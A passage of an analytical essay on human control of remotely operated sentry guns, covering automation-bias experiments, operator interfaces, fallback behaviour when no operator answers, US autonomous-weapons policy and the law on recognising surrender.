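Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and that officials often considered the requirement for human control met if there was "a warm body" at the controls. Sentry operators face much the same boredom as Patriot crews, but the comparison has limits. Patriot crews saw fast-moving tracks on a radar display, whereas a sentry operator usually has a picture of a person and several minutes to study it.

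### How often people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Experiments have found both, and the results depend heavily on who took part and what they could check.

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot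 had warned them that it could be wrong, but they did not know that its answers were random.

In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy dropped from 72% before the advice to 54% after the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people, they reversed their answer 67% of the time when it disagreed, and their accuracy dropped from 65% to 41%.

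These participants could check the robot's answer only against a faint memory. Their initial confidence averaged about 55 out of 100, so it was reasonable to defer to a partner who might have seen better. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an operator who has a clear live picture and ten minutes to study it. It is more relevant to one who glances up from another screen and sees a grey blur that the software has already labelled.

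Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task in which people could check the advice themselves. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shapes of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. Participants then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23% of the rounds with advice.

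People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer after its advice. Their estimated probability of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. These differences are modest, and changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. But the differences suggest that a short introductory course on AI could make a sentry operator trust it too much.

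In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to work out the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the comparison group. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right. For the rounds with wrong advice alone, the researchers used a statistical model and estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

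A rate of 8.3% would be encouraging for a sentry gun, but an operator who approved that share of the 100 false labels in the invented example would still approve fire on about eight harmless people. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, whether AI or human, as extensively tested.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. This is doubtful, because the 45% seems to include rounds in which a cadet gave the right answer, heard the AI agree and had no reason to change it. The 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, so one would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice in total, close to the 516 that they count.

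Better evidence of aversion comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

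These participants are much closer to real sentry operators than members of the public are, and their reluctance to approve a machine's recommendations is good news. But it doesn't show that they approve the right ones. A soldier who approves 60 of 100 strikes recommended by a colleague and 50 of 100 recommended by software is warier of the software, but may still be approving the wrong 50. To test soldiers' judgment, researchers would need to know which recommendations were right, as Kahn and colleagues did.

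The experiment also contrasts with reports from the war in Gaza that Israeli operators approved targets suggested by an AI system, Lavender, in as little as 20 seconds. The paper mentions these reports in a passage quoted by a reader of Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected how much confidence in a target Israeli commanders required. If they are right, commanders made much of the decision when they set that threshold. The same could happen with a sentry gun if the operator had orders to approve any target that the software rated above 90%.

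Studies disagree about automation bias, and much of the disagreement seems to come from who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited them. The few studies that found bias in similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it.

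This is reassuring, because a trained sentry operator is an expert on a familiar task. But an operator in the sixth month of a dull posting may come to resemble an online worker who wants to get through the queue. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short to show how months of uneventful watching affect judgement.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot or a human assistant for three months, then gave them a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 48% of the cadets changed their answer, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study does not measure automation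 bias, but it suggests that people are easily swayed by advice of any kind, including a colleague's.

### What the operator never sees

An operator can answer carefully and still have little control if the system presents the wrong question. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias from a deeper problem. In automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the software's choice. In the deeper problem, the system has narrowed the options before the commander knows there is a choice. The article places more blame on the military institutions that reward speed than on the software.

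A sentry gun's screen might offer only "fire" and "ignore". A guard at the fence would also think of waiting, calling out again, switching on a floodlight or sending a patrol. With only two buttons, an operator who is uneasy about ignoring someone may shoot a person whom a patrol could have arrested. Adding a button to send a patrol would be cheap, but somebody would have to keep a patrol ready.

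The buttons an operator is given also affect who feels responsible. *Don't blame me (2026)* describes an experiment in which people overseeing drones could only approve or ignore an AI's recommendations. Those who had a choice saw responsibility as shared between themselves, the AI and its developer. The researchers argue that if an AI offered only one suitable and one unsuitable option, oversight would be ineffective and it would be unreasonable to hold the overseer morally responsible. By that reasoning, an army that gives its sentry operators no sensible alternative to firing shares the blame when they fire.

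### One approval, several targets

An operator's approval might cover one person or a whole group. The US Army's ATLAS project, which put target-recognition software in the turret of an armoured vehicle, set off an argument about this in 2019. ATLAS worked much like a sentry gun. Its software searched infrared camera images, listed possible targets and turned the gun towards the one a soldier chose.

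For its ATLAS project, the US Army asked companies for technology to "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least three times faster" than crews could by hand, the BBC's *US seeks to allay fears over killer robots* reported. After commentators took this to mean the gun would choose its own targets, the Army revised the notice to emphasise the human role. In Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019), engineers said the gun could not fire unless a soldier pressed a palm switch. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley and critic of autonomous weapons, replied that the Army could easily remove that step later.

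Bruce Jette, then the Army's head of acquisition, soon described a looser arrangement to Breaking Defense. The software might propose five targets, a human might approve them all at once, and the gun would shoot them in sequence. Jette also suggested that an officer watching drone pictures could clear "a platoon of robots" to fire on a whole group of targets. Russell objected that the algorithm would then be recognising the targets and making the firing decisions. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, praised the project as a sensible way to learn what such weapons could and couldn't do.

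Russell's objection is strongest when software decides who belongs to the group. If an officer approves fire on "the group by the treeline" and the software later counts a shepherd as a member, the officer has not assessed the shepherd. But an officer who looks at each of five people and approves fire on only those five has made five decisions, though quickly.

An approval that covers several people can go out of date. If one approval covers five people and the gun takes ten seconds over each, it reaches the fifth person 40 seconds after the first. By then that person may have surrendered, or a child may have run into the line of fire. A mistake also becomes more likely with more targets. If each label has a 90% chance of being right, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all five are right is only 59%. The mistakes may well not be independent, since five farm workers walking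 together could all look like a patrol.

Sometimes a single target on the screen is a group of people. In a 2020 trial, a reporter for Breaking Defense (2020) tapped a picture of enemy infantry, and ATLAS aimed a 50 mm cannon and selected a burst of explosive shells, adjusted to the shape of the formation. The infantry were dummies, and the Army had disabled the firing button for visitors. In combat, one such tap could select everyone in the formation, including anyone trying to surrender. A sentry gun with a grenade launcher raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

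A cautious army could make each approval cover only the people the operator has marked, expire after a few seconds and lapse if anyone else enters the camera's view. This would delay firing. The Army's slogan for ATLAS was "time is a weapon", and according to *Army Test-Drives Advanced Targeting System*, the software let crews engage three targets in the time they would normally need for one. But on a border, an army should usually use the time that software saves on aiming to let the operator look for longer.

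### Soldiers also shoot the wrong people

Supporters of automation reply that soldiers without software make terrible mistakes too. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* cites estimates that friendly fire causes up to 20% of wartime casualties. Jette argued that soldiers under extreme stress might make more mistakes than a properly programmed robot.

People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under great stress, rejected that identification.

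In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, describes a mistake that people made without AI. In August 2009, twenty hours into a battle in the mountains, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and the platoon wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions in the information might have prevented this. He still wants a human to decide in close ground combat, because judging intent there depends on context that software does not understand.

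Human error is a good reason to give soldiers better information, but a weaker reason to let a sentry gun fire without approval. Much of the argument rests on the stress of combat, and an operator in a control room is usually rested and not under fire. A fair test would compare a calm operator using software with the software alone, at the same fence and with the same mix of attackers and harmless people. Neither the friendly-fire estimates nor Ramos's story includes that comparison.

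A software error can also affect many guns. A frightened sentry may misread one figure in the dark, but if a program mistakes a walking stick for a rifle, every gun running that program may do the same until somebody corrects it. Engineers can correct all the guns at once, though, which isn't possible with human sentries.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The best-supported remedy is to give the operator an independent way to check the software. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs encourage people to question and verify a system's output. Explanations are less certain to help. Kahn and colleagues also warn that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, while *Black Box Warfare* found that explanations reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation.

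Asking operators for their own opinion first does not seem to be enough. Participants in both Holbrook's and Kahn's experiments answered before receiving any advice. Holbrook's participants, who could not recheck the picture, abandoned their answers most of the time when the robot disagreed. Kahn's cadets, who could recheck it, rarely followed wrong advice. The groups and tasks also differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that operators need evidence they can recheck. On a sentry gun, this could be the view from a second camera at another angle, without a "hostile" label.

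ATLAS's designers wanted the gunner to look through the gun's own sight before firing, and they let the crew add or delete targets on the software's list. Breaking Defense pointed out that a soldier in a hurry could skip looking through the sight. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, added that details such as colour could matter, since a red outline around a target encourages firing more than a yellow one. This is plausible, but Scharre offered no measurements.

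There is less evidence for a forced delay. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set time before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced over-reliance, but its participants were planning healthy meals. Still, an operator guarding a fence would often have time for a delay. A walker covers 42 metres in 30 seconds and a runner 120, so a delay of that length would make little difference when someone is first seen 2 km away. If someone appeared 100 metres away with a weapon, the operator would need a way to skip the delay, and might get into the habit of skipping it.

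None of these experiments tested whether adding a second approver helps, and the cases give reason for caution. In the Ramos case, several people confirmed the same mistake, and the F-18 was shot down under a system in which one headquarters directed several crews. Tossell's cadets followed a human adviser about as readily as a robot, and an officer who hears "hostile, request permission to fire" from a trusted sergeant has already received advice. A second approver is therefore likely to help most if they look at the scene before hearing the first one's opinion and can refuse without harm to themselves.

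Some evidence suggests that training helps, though Kahn and colleagues admit they cannot prove it explains the cadets' better results. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the public, although the researchers allowed for this in their model. The kind of training probably matters more than the amount. Hawley criticises the Army for teaching Patriot crews "rote drills", and recommends difficult cases that teach them when the system is likely to be wrong. After 2003 the Army added such cases to its training and taught crews to question the software's classifications. Similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially in situations crews had not practised.

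Supervisors could mix realistic false alarms into sentry operators' ordinary shifts, with the gun safely disconnected, and record how many each operator approves. Operators would get practice at refusing, and the army would learn how often its own operators approve false alarms at its own fence, instead of relying on a figure from cadets looking at aircraft. If that rate rose at night or when an operator took on more guns, the army would have to assign more operators and give up some of the savings for which it bought the guns.

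## What should the weapon do when no operator answers?

Training and better screens help only if somebody is at the desk. A gun with a human in the loop does not fire without approval, and this is the most important part of its default behavior. Designers still have to decide whether it should also sound a siren, call out to the intruder or send the request to another post. Some military writers argue that a weapon should be able to keep fighting on its own when it loses contact with its operator.

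### Why nobody is answering

There may be no answer because nobody is on shift. This is the simplest case, since the owner knows in advance and can lock the gun. A storm, a digger or an attacker may cut the link between the gun and the control room. The operator may be at the desk but busy with other alarms, or may be dead or captured. A request with a time limit may also expire while the operator is still deciding.

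Software can distinguish some of the reasons an operator might not answer. It can check whether anyone has logged in, and it can detect a broken link if the control room sends a short "heartbeat" message every second and several in a row fail to arrive. But if the link works and nobody responds, the operator could be dead, asleep or busy with other alarms. Engineers can narrow down the possibilities by making the operator press a button every few minutes, as some train drivers must. A missed press would alert the guardroom, perhaps before any intruder appeared.

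Links can also fail partially. If the picture arrives five seconds late, someone running at 4 metres a second is 20 metres from where the screen shows them. An approval can also arrive late, after the person has stopped or put their hands up. The control room can stamp each approval with the time, so the gun rejects any more than a second or two old.

The human is still in the loop if an unanswered request to fire lapses when its time limit expires. If the request instead turns into permission after 30 seconds, then even with a button marked "approve" on the screen, the human is only on the loop, because the weapon can fire without their approval.

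### What each default risks

If no operator answers, a gun that holds fire and keeps tracking may let an attacker through. How much that matters depends on what the fence protects and whether anyone else can respond. A barrel that follows someone may also frighten them into running or shooting. However, the recording made during tracking helps whoever takes over, because it shows where the person came from and what they were carrying.

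Sounding an alarm carries little risk and brings people who can look for themselves. It fails if it travels over the same broken link as the request, so the gun needs a siren that guards can hear or a separate radio. Guards also learn to ignore alarms that are often false. A siren helps most when the link is down or the operator is dead, and least when the operator is already overwhelmed by alarms.

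An automatic warning may persuade a lost farmer or a smuggler to turn back. But nobody may be listening if the person answers, and an attacker who hears the same recording repeated regardless of the reply learns that the post is unattended.

Passing the request to another post works well when the problem affects only one post. If each of two posts fails to answer one request in 20, and their failures are independent, both fail only once in 400. But the second post adds almost nothing if both rely on the same cable or the same attack overwhelms both. Its operator may also lack local knowledge. Each operator may assume the other is handling the request, so the system has to show clearly which of them has it.

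Non-lethal means, such as the rubber bullets and nauseating tone that Samsung's robot offered, are an imperfect compromise. A rubber bullet can blind or kill at close range and does little at long range, and an armed attacker may shoot back. Automatic non-lethal fire at a person is still automatic force, and American policy covers it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, applies to both lethal and non-lethal force. It exempts non-lethal autonomous weapons from senior review only if they use non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

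Firing is the only default that could stop an attacker at once with nobody present, but it is also the only one that could kill a harmless person with nobody there to notice the mistake and cease fire. For example, if the operator's link to the gun has failed, the first people to approach may well be the technicians coming to repair it.

An owner can combine several of these defaults, and the best combination depends on what has failed. The gun also holds fire in every row below.

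| Why nobody answers | What still works | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on shift | The link, and guards elsewhere | Lock the gun in advance and send alarms to a staffed post |
| Link down | Cameras, siren and loudspeaker at the gun | Sound the siren, try a spare link and send a guard |
| Operator overwhelmed | Everything, but slowly | Pass the most urgent requests to another post |
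| Operator dead or captured | Perhaps everything, under enemy control | Lock out the control room and alert another post |
| Request timed out | Everything | Repeat the request and alert a supervisor |

A captured control room may be the most dangerous case, because the gun could receive a valid approval from the wrong person. Requiring approval before firing gives no protection in that case. Another post needs to be able to cancel the room's authority to approve fire, and the guards need a cutoff switch at the gun in case that fails.

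### The American rule on lost communications

The United States used to have an explicit rule for weapons that lost contact with their operators. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the earlier version of Directive 3000.09, applied it to semi-autonomous weapons (roughly, those with a human in the loop) on unmanned platforms. Designers had to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" the weapon would not select and engage targets by itself. It could still engage targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

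That exception makes sense for a missile already on its way to a ship, but it suits a sentry gun badly. An operator might select a person as a target just before the link fails, and that person might surrender a minute later, when no operator can see it. An approval that expires within seconds would prevent the gun from firing on that person, but the 2012 rule did not require one.

The 2023 text of the directive no longer includes the lost-communications sentence. Its more general rule requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A sentry gun that loses its link halfway through a burst would probably have to stop under this rule, if its operator meant to watch the target throughout. But the rule doesn't mention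 lost links, and how it applies depends heavily on what the commander intended.

Removing the 2012 rule changed less than it appears to. The rule was part of a paragraph describing weapons that could skip a special review by senior officials, and those officials could still approve a weapon outside that paragraph. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon skips the review only if it has no mode intended for autonomous operation. A gun designed to start choosing its own targets when the link fails has such a mode, so it would need the review unless it fell under one of the exemptions for defence against equipment such as missiles. Both versions therefore let a unit use a gun that waits for an operator without senior review, but require that review for a gun that attacks people once contact is lost. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, annotated the changes he thought most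 significant and did not mention the rule's removal. He had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, so his silence suggests that he saw little change in substance.

The old rule covered a gun on a concrete tower only if the tower was an "unmanned platform". The 2023 directive defines a remotely operated platform as one in the air, on land, at sea or in space that an operator actively controls from elsewhere. The definition doesn't require the platform to move, so a tower plausibly qualifies. This matters less now because the current rules on engagements and on autonomous modes apply to weapon systems generally, fixed or mobile.

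A broken link causes a different problem for a gun with a human on the loop, because the operator can no longer stop the gun if the stop command travels over that link. The 2023 directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon system fails, and it lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. Together, these definitions imply that such a gun needs some other means of stopping, such as a second link or an automatic shutdown.

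Someone near the weapon may be able to stop it when no operator answers. As Scharre explains, the 2012 directive exempted a supervised base-defense weapon from senior review only if people were at the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. The 2023 version allows a supervised weapon to defend a base from a distance without that review. This exemption covers only weapons that attack equipment, such as incoming missiles, but an anti-drone turret that loses its link with nobody nearby could still endanger people.

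The Department of Defense also states that minimising failures does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by "never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch (2023) replies that never engaging may be right when a weapon targets people or works without meaningful human control. A sentry gun that faces an unidentified person while no operator answers meets both conditions. Human Rights Watch also notes that the department's directive binds only the Defense Department. An American border agency or police force that installed a sentry gun would not have to follow it.

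The directive's text may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, and no updated directive appears to be public as of December 2026.

### Trophy's shutdown

Israel's Trophy system reportedly has a stricter default. Trophy protects vehicles by detecting incoming rockets and missiles with radar and firing a burst of metal at them. Like other missile defences, it has to work automatically. But when mounted on an unmanned vehicle, it reportedly shuts down if the vehicle loses contact with its operator.

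Shutting down by default leaves the vehicle unprotected just when it may be under attack. Trophy's designers apparently accepted that risk even though the system aims at rockets. One plausible reason is that its burst can injure soldiers walking beside the vehicle, and an operator who has lost contact can't see whether anyone is there. The argument for shutting down is stronger for a gun that aims at people. Shutting down may also be less risky at a fixed post, which can have guards close by.

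### The Gaza fence in October 2023

The remotely operated guns on the Gaza fence faced almost every kind of failure at once on 7 October 2023. Press reconstructions describe Hamas drones dropping explosives on the gun towers, cameras and communications masts early in the attack. Fighters then broke through the fence at dozens of points and overran the army base at Nahal Oz, where they killed or abducted many of the soldiers who had been watching the border on screens.

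A gun wrecked by an explosive cannot fire, whether or not it needs human approval. Thicker armour, defences against drones and more guards would have dealt with that failure. Automatic fire could have helped only where a gun survived but had lost its link or its operator, and it is unclear how many guns were in that position.

Unarmed people from Gaza also came through the gaps in the fence that day, and the attackers took hostages back into Gaza. A gun set to shoot anyone near the fence could have killed the hostages. When the attack began, most people running at the fence were probably attackers, but a gun left to fire by itself would have kept firing after that changed.

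The attack shows that remote control can concentrate risk, because an attacker who captures one control room may disable every gun connected to it. Soldiers in towers can keep fighting even if headquarters falls. An army that replaces them with remote guns therefore needs a second control room some distance away, and enough soldiers nearby to defend the line without the guns.

### The gun that failed in Korea in May 2020

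On 3 May 2020, North Korean troops fired a heavy machine gun across the demilitarized zone, and four rounds hit a South Korean guard post. The South Koreans tried to return fire with a K6, a standard 12.7 mm heavy machine gun set up for remote firing, not an SGR-A1 or a Super aEgis II. According to the South Korean military's later account, the K6 did not fire because its firing pin, the part that strikes the cartridge, had broken.

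By that account, the order to fire the K6 came about 20 minutes after the first shots. Soldiers then switched to the K3, a lighter machine gun, and returned fire 32 minutes after the North Koreans had begun. They later also fired a K6 by hand.

The decision therefore took about 20 minutes, and the broken gun added about 12 more. A fully automatic K6 could have responded within seconds, but the broken pin would still have kept it from firing. Regular test firing would have addressed this problem. In this case, soldiers at the post made up for it with another weapon.

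A twenty-minute delay would be far too long if attackers were climbing the fence, but nobody was, and the South Koreans suffered no casualties. They also had good reason to take their time, because the North Koreans may have fired by mistake. The United Nations Command, which oversees the armistice, investigated and could not determine whether the shots were deliberate, though it found that both sides had violated the armistice. A gun that returned fire automatically might have turned an accident into a battle before any officer on either side knew what had happened.

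### When would firing have the lower expected cost?

Elementary decision theory offers a way to compare firing with holding fire. Let *p* be the probability that the person is hostile, *W* the cost of shooting someone harmless and *M* the cost of missing an attacker. Firing is a mistake only if the person is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. Holding fire is a mistake only if the person is hostile, so its expected cost is *pM*. Firing has the lower expected cost when

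(1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*, which means *p* > *W*/(*W* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *p* must exceed 0.5. If a wrongful shot is ten times as bad as a missed attacker, *p* must exceed 10/11, or about 0.91, and if it is a hundred times as bad, about 0.99. In the earlier example of a quiet border, only 9% of the "hostile" labels were right, so the label alone gives a *p* of 0.09, far below all three thresholds.

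The formula assumes that a shot always stops an attacker. If a shot stops the attacker only with probability *s*, the threshold for *p* rises to *W*/(*W* + *sM*). When *W* is ten times *M* and *s* is 0.5, *p* must exceed 0.95.

Other defences also raise the threshold, because they reduce *M*. If a siren, a second fence and reserve guards together cut the harm from a missed attacker by 80%, a wrongful shot that was ten times as bad as a missed attacker becomes 50 times as bad, and *p* must exceed 0.98. Adding guards and fences therefore weakens the case for automatic fire, and it makes the site safer whether or not the gun fires.

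An unanswered request can be evidence about *p*, since attackers sometimes cut cables and kill operators. But the evidence is weak if the link often fails for ordinary reasons. Suppose bad weather and faults break it 12 times a year, and an attacker cuts it once in ten years. Over ten years there would be 120 ordinary failures and one attack, so treating every broken link as an attack would be wrong more than 99% of the time. Several links failing at once, just after an explosion, would be much stronger evidence of an attack, though the person on camera could still be a guard running for cover.

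The formula has more serious faults than uncertain numbers. It assumes the gun must either shoot now or never shoot, but when a person is 2 km away, there is time to sound an alarm and wait for more information. An army can also get almost any answer from the formula by choosing *M*. If an attacker might kill 50 people and a wrongful shot kills one, the threshold falls to 1/51, or about 0.02, so under the formula the gun should shoot someone who is 97% likely to be harmless.

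The law does not permit that reasoning. Under law-enforcement rules, lethal force requires an imminent threat to life, and a 95% chance that someone is an enemy soldier does not make it 95% likely that they are about to kill. In war, proportionality involves a trade-off only when the attack is aimed at a lawful target, so a large expected benefit does not entitle an army to aim at a probable civilian. The formula can show that automatic fire would be a bad bet, but a *p* above the threshold does not make a shot lawful.

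### Does holding fire invite attacks on the link?

If a gun always holds fire without its operator, an attacker can disable it by cutting a cable or jamming a radio, and one cut may disable a whole row of guns. An enemy who knows this will attack the link first. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives a related reason for interest in autonomous weapons, which is that they could operate where communications are poor or blocked by an enemy. War on the Rocks calls such weapons increasingly critical as the American military prepares for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

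The argument for letting a weapon fire without approval when it loses contact is much stronger for a drone hundreds of kilometres from its operator than for a gun bolted to a tower. The drone depends on radio, which an enemy can jam, and nobody can walk over to it. A fixed gun can have two buried cables on different routes, with a radio as a third link. An attacker would have to defeat all three, and cutting the first cable could alert the guards before the other links failed.

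Firing automatically when the link to the operator fails would also give the enemy a different reason to attack that link. Anyone who cut the cable could make the gun shoot whoever came next, including the owner's repair crew or refugees. An enemy could do this deliberately to discredit the army. A gun that holds fire when its link fails leaves a gap in the defences that guards can fill.

The military case is strongest at an isolated post that no reserve could reach for an hour. There, *M* is large and sirens don't help much. But a soldier in a nearby bunker with a wired trigger could still decide whether to fire if the main link failed, although this would give up some of the staff savings and safety that the remote gun was meant to provide. An army that won't station anyone close enough to do this has to accept that the gun may not fire when no operator answers.

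Some defenders of automatic fire would limit it to places where mistakes are unlikely. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse the sensors, but not in close combat on the ground. A cleared strip beside a fence falls between the two, because it has few objects to confuse a camera but the people who enter it can be deserters, refugees or the army's own patrols.

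During an invasion, a commander who knows that every civilian and friendly soldier has left the strip might want the guns to keep firing if the control room falls. The commander would be deciding for one place and a few hours, with knowledge of the situation, and could be held accountable for the decision. A default that starts automatic fire whenever the heartbeat stops would also start it on a quiet night after a digger hit the cable.

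## Can a machine demand surrender and recognise it?

A sentry gun needs only a loudspeaker and a recording to demand surrender. Judging the response is much harder. Software can pick out raised hands in a clear picture, but a person who doesn't raise them may be deaf, wounded, unable to understand the recording or too far away to hear it. Misreading the response can get someone killed if the gun fires by itself after a failed challenge, whereas it usually causes a delay of only a few minutes if an operator must approve each shot.

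### How an automatic challenge works

When the software detects something and classifies it as human, it plays a warning, such as an order to stop. It may also play a request for a password, or an order to drop any weapon and raise both hands. A timer starts, and until it runs out the software checks the microphone audio for the password and the camera images for a change of posture.

A correct password ends the challenge. If the software detects a surrender, it can hold fire and call a patrol to make the arrest. If it detects neither a correct password nor a surrender, it can repeat the warning, alert an operator or, on a gun with an automatic firing mode, shoot.

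The system has to wait long enough for the person to respond. At 600 metres, sound takes almost two seconds to arrive, and a five-second message in three languages takes another 15. The person then has to work out where the voice is coming from, understand it and perhaps put down a heavy load. A limit of 20 seconds would leave about three seconds for this. A walker covers only 84 metres in a full minute, so an operator who can detect people at long range has little reason to set such a short limit.

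Speech also has a much shorter useful range than the gun. In open air, sound loses about six decibels each time the distance doubles. A loudspeaker that produces 120 decibels at one metre would produce about 62 at 800 metres, roughly the level of ordinary conversation, if no wind or engine drowned it out. A reply shouted at 90 decibels would reach the gun's microphone at about 32, the level of a whisper. The loudspeaker can therefore reach people whose answers the microphone can't pick up. The SGR-A1's password check reportedly worked only within 10 metres, although its machine gun could reach 800. Beyond 10 metres, the software would have to interpret a person's response from camera images.

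### What the makers have shown

Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, an entry in a weapons database, describes how the SGR-A1 tries to identify people through voice recognition and an access code. "Voice recognition" could mean recognising the words or the speaker. An infiltrator who had overheard the password could pass a check of the words, and a newly arrived soldier could fail a check of the speaker. Published descriptions list an alarm, rubber bullets and live fire as possible next steps, but don't establish that software ever chose among them.

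Some accounts also say the SGR-A1 can recognise raised arms or a dropped weapon as surrender. The public evidence for this is a test with a "surrendering enemy soldier", shown in a 2007 photograph published by Human Rights Watch. The photograph shows that somebody acted out a surrender in front of the robot, but not what the software detected or how often it failed. Samsung's sales literature, quoted by IFSEC Global, promoted speed: "Unexpected intrusions often call for immediate action."

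No public test appears to measure how well the Super aEgis II's software interprets people's behaviour after its speech interface warns them.

There is much better evidence that people will surrender to a machine when other people are operating it. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, recounts how a Russian conscript, Ruslan Anitin, followed a small Ukrainian drone out of a trench in 2023. By August 2024 Ukraine was using drones with speakers and microphones to organise such surrenders, and its "I Want to Live" hotline arranged more than 4,000 surrenders through drone guidance. Unlike someone who wanders up to a sentry gun, a soldier who has called a hotline has arranged the surrender in advance, so the soldier knows what to do when the drone arrives and its crew knows whom to expect.

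### What the law counts as surrender

Two articles of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, govern what the gun may do next. In the text published by the United Nations, article 40 forbids ordering that there be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this or fighting on that basis. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone *hors de combat*, which means anyone who is in the enemy's power, "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" or cannot fight back because of wounds or sickness. The protection ends if the person commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

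Article 41 also protects anyone the attacker "should" have recognised as *hors de combat* in the circumstances, even if the attacker didn't. If a reasonable soldier with the same pictures would have noticed the raised hands, an army therefore can't excuse the shooting by showing that its software missed them.

Israel and the United States have not ratified the protocol, but similar rules bind them through customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as law. In their study of customary law for the Red Cross, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck found that the ban on refusing to spare survivors and the protection of people who surrender both apply in civil wars as well as wars between states.

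The treaties don't list the gestures that count as surrender. *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (2018) proposes a three-part test. The person must do something that clearly shows they no longer intend to fight, the other side must reasonably be able to notice it, and the person must submit unconditionally to their captor.

An army at war generally has no duty to offer enemy soldiers the chance to surrender before attacking them, although law-enforcement rules on warnings are stricter. An enemy soldier who surrenders gains protection from attack. Civilians who take no part in the fighting already have that protection, and they keep it even if they ignore a sentry's demand to surrender, because failing to surrender does not by itself make anyone a lawful target.

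Many challenges order people to turn back. According to *The Rule of Surrender*, states do not regard retreat as surrender, so an enemy soldier who obeys the order and walks away remains a lawful target in war. But if a gun shot people for obeying, nobody who knew this would obey the order, so its owner would have good reason to spare people who turn back even where the law did not require it.

How hard an attacker must look for signs of surrender depends on the situation. Soldiers attacking at speed in the dark may reasonably miss them. A commander who has an enemy pinned down should check with night-vision goggles or strong binoculars if there is time. A sentry gun on a quiet fence is much closer to the commander's situation, since it already has a thermal camera and the person may be minutes away.

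The owner of a gun on a tower may not ignore a surrender just because the gun can't take prisoners. According to American military logs published in 2010, two Iraqi insurgents got out of a truck and tried to surrender to an Apache helicopter. A military lawyer advised the crew that people could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed both men. The scholar Adam Roberts called the advice "dogmatic and wrong". Article 41 requires captors who can't evacuate prisoners because of unusual combat conditions to release them and take feasible precautions for their safety.

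### How a challenge can fail

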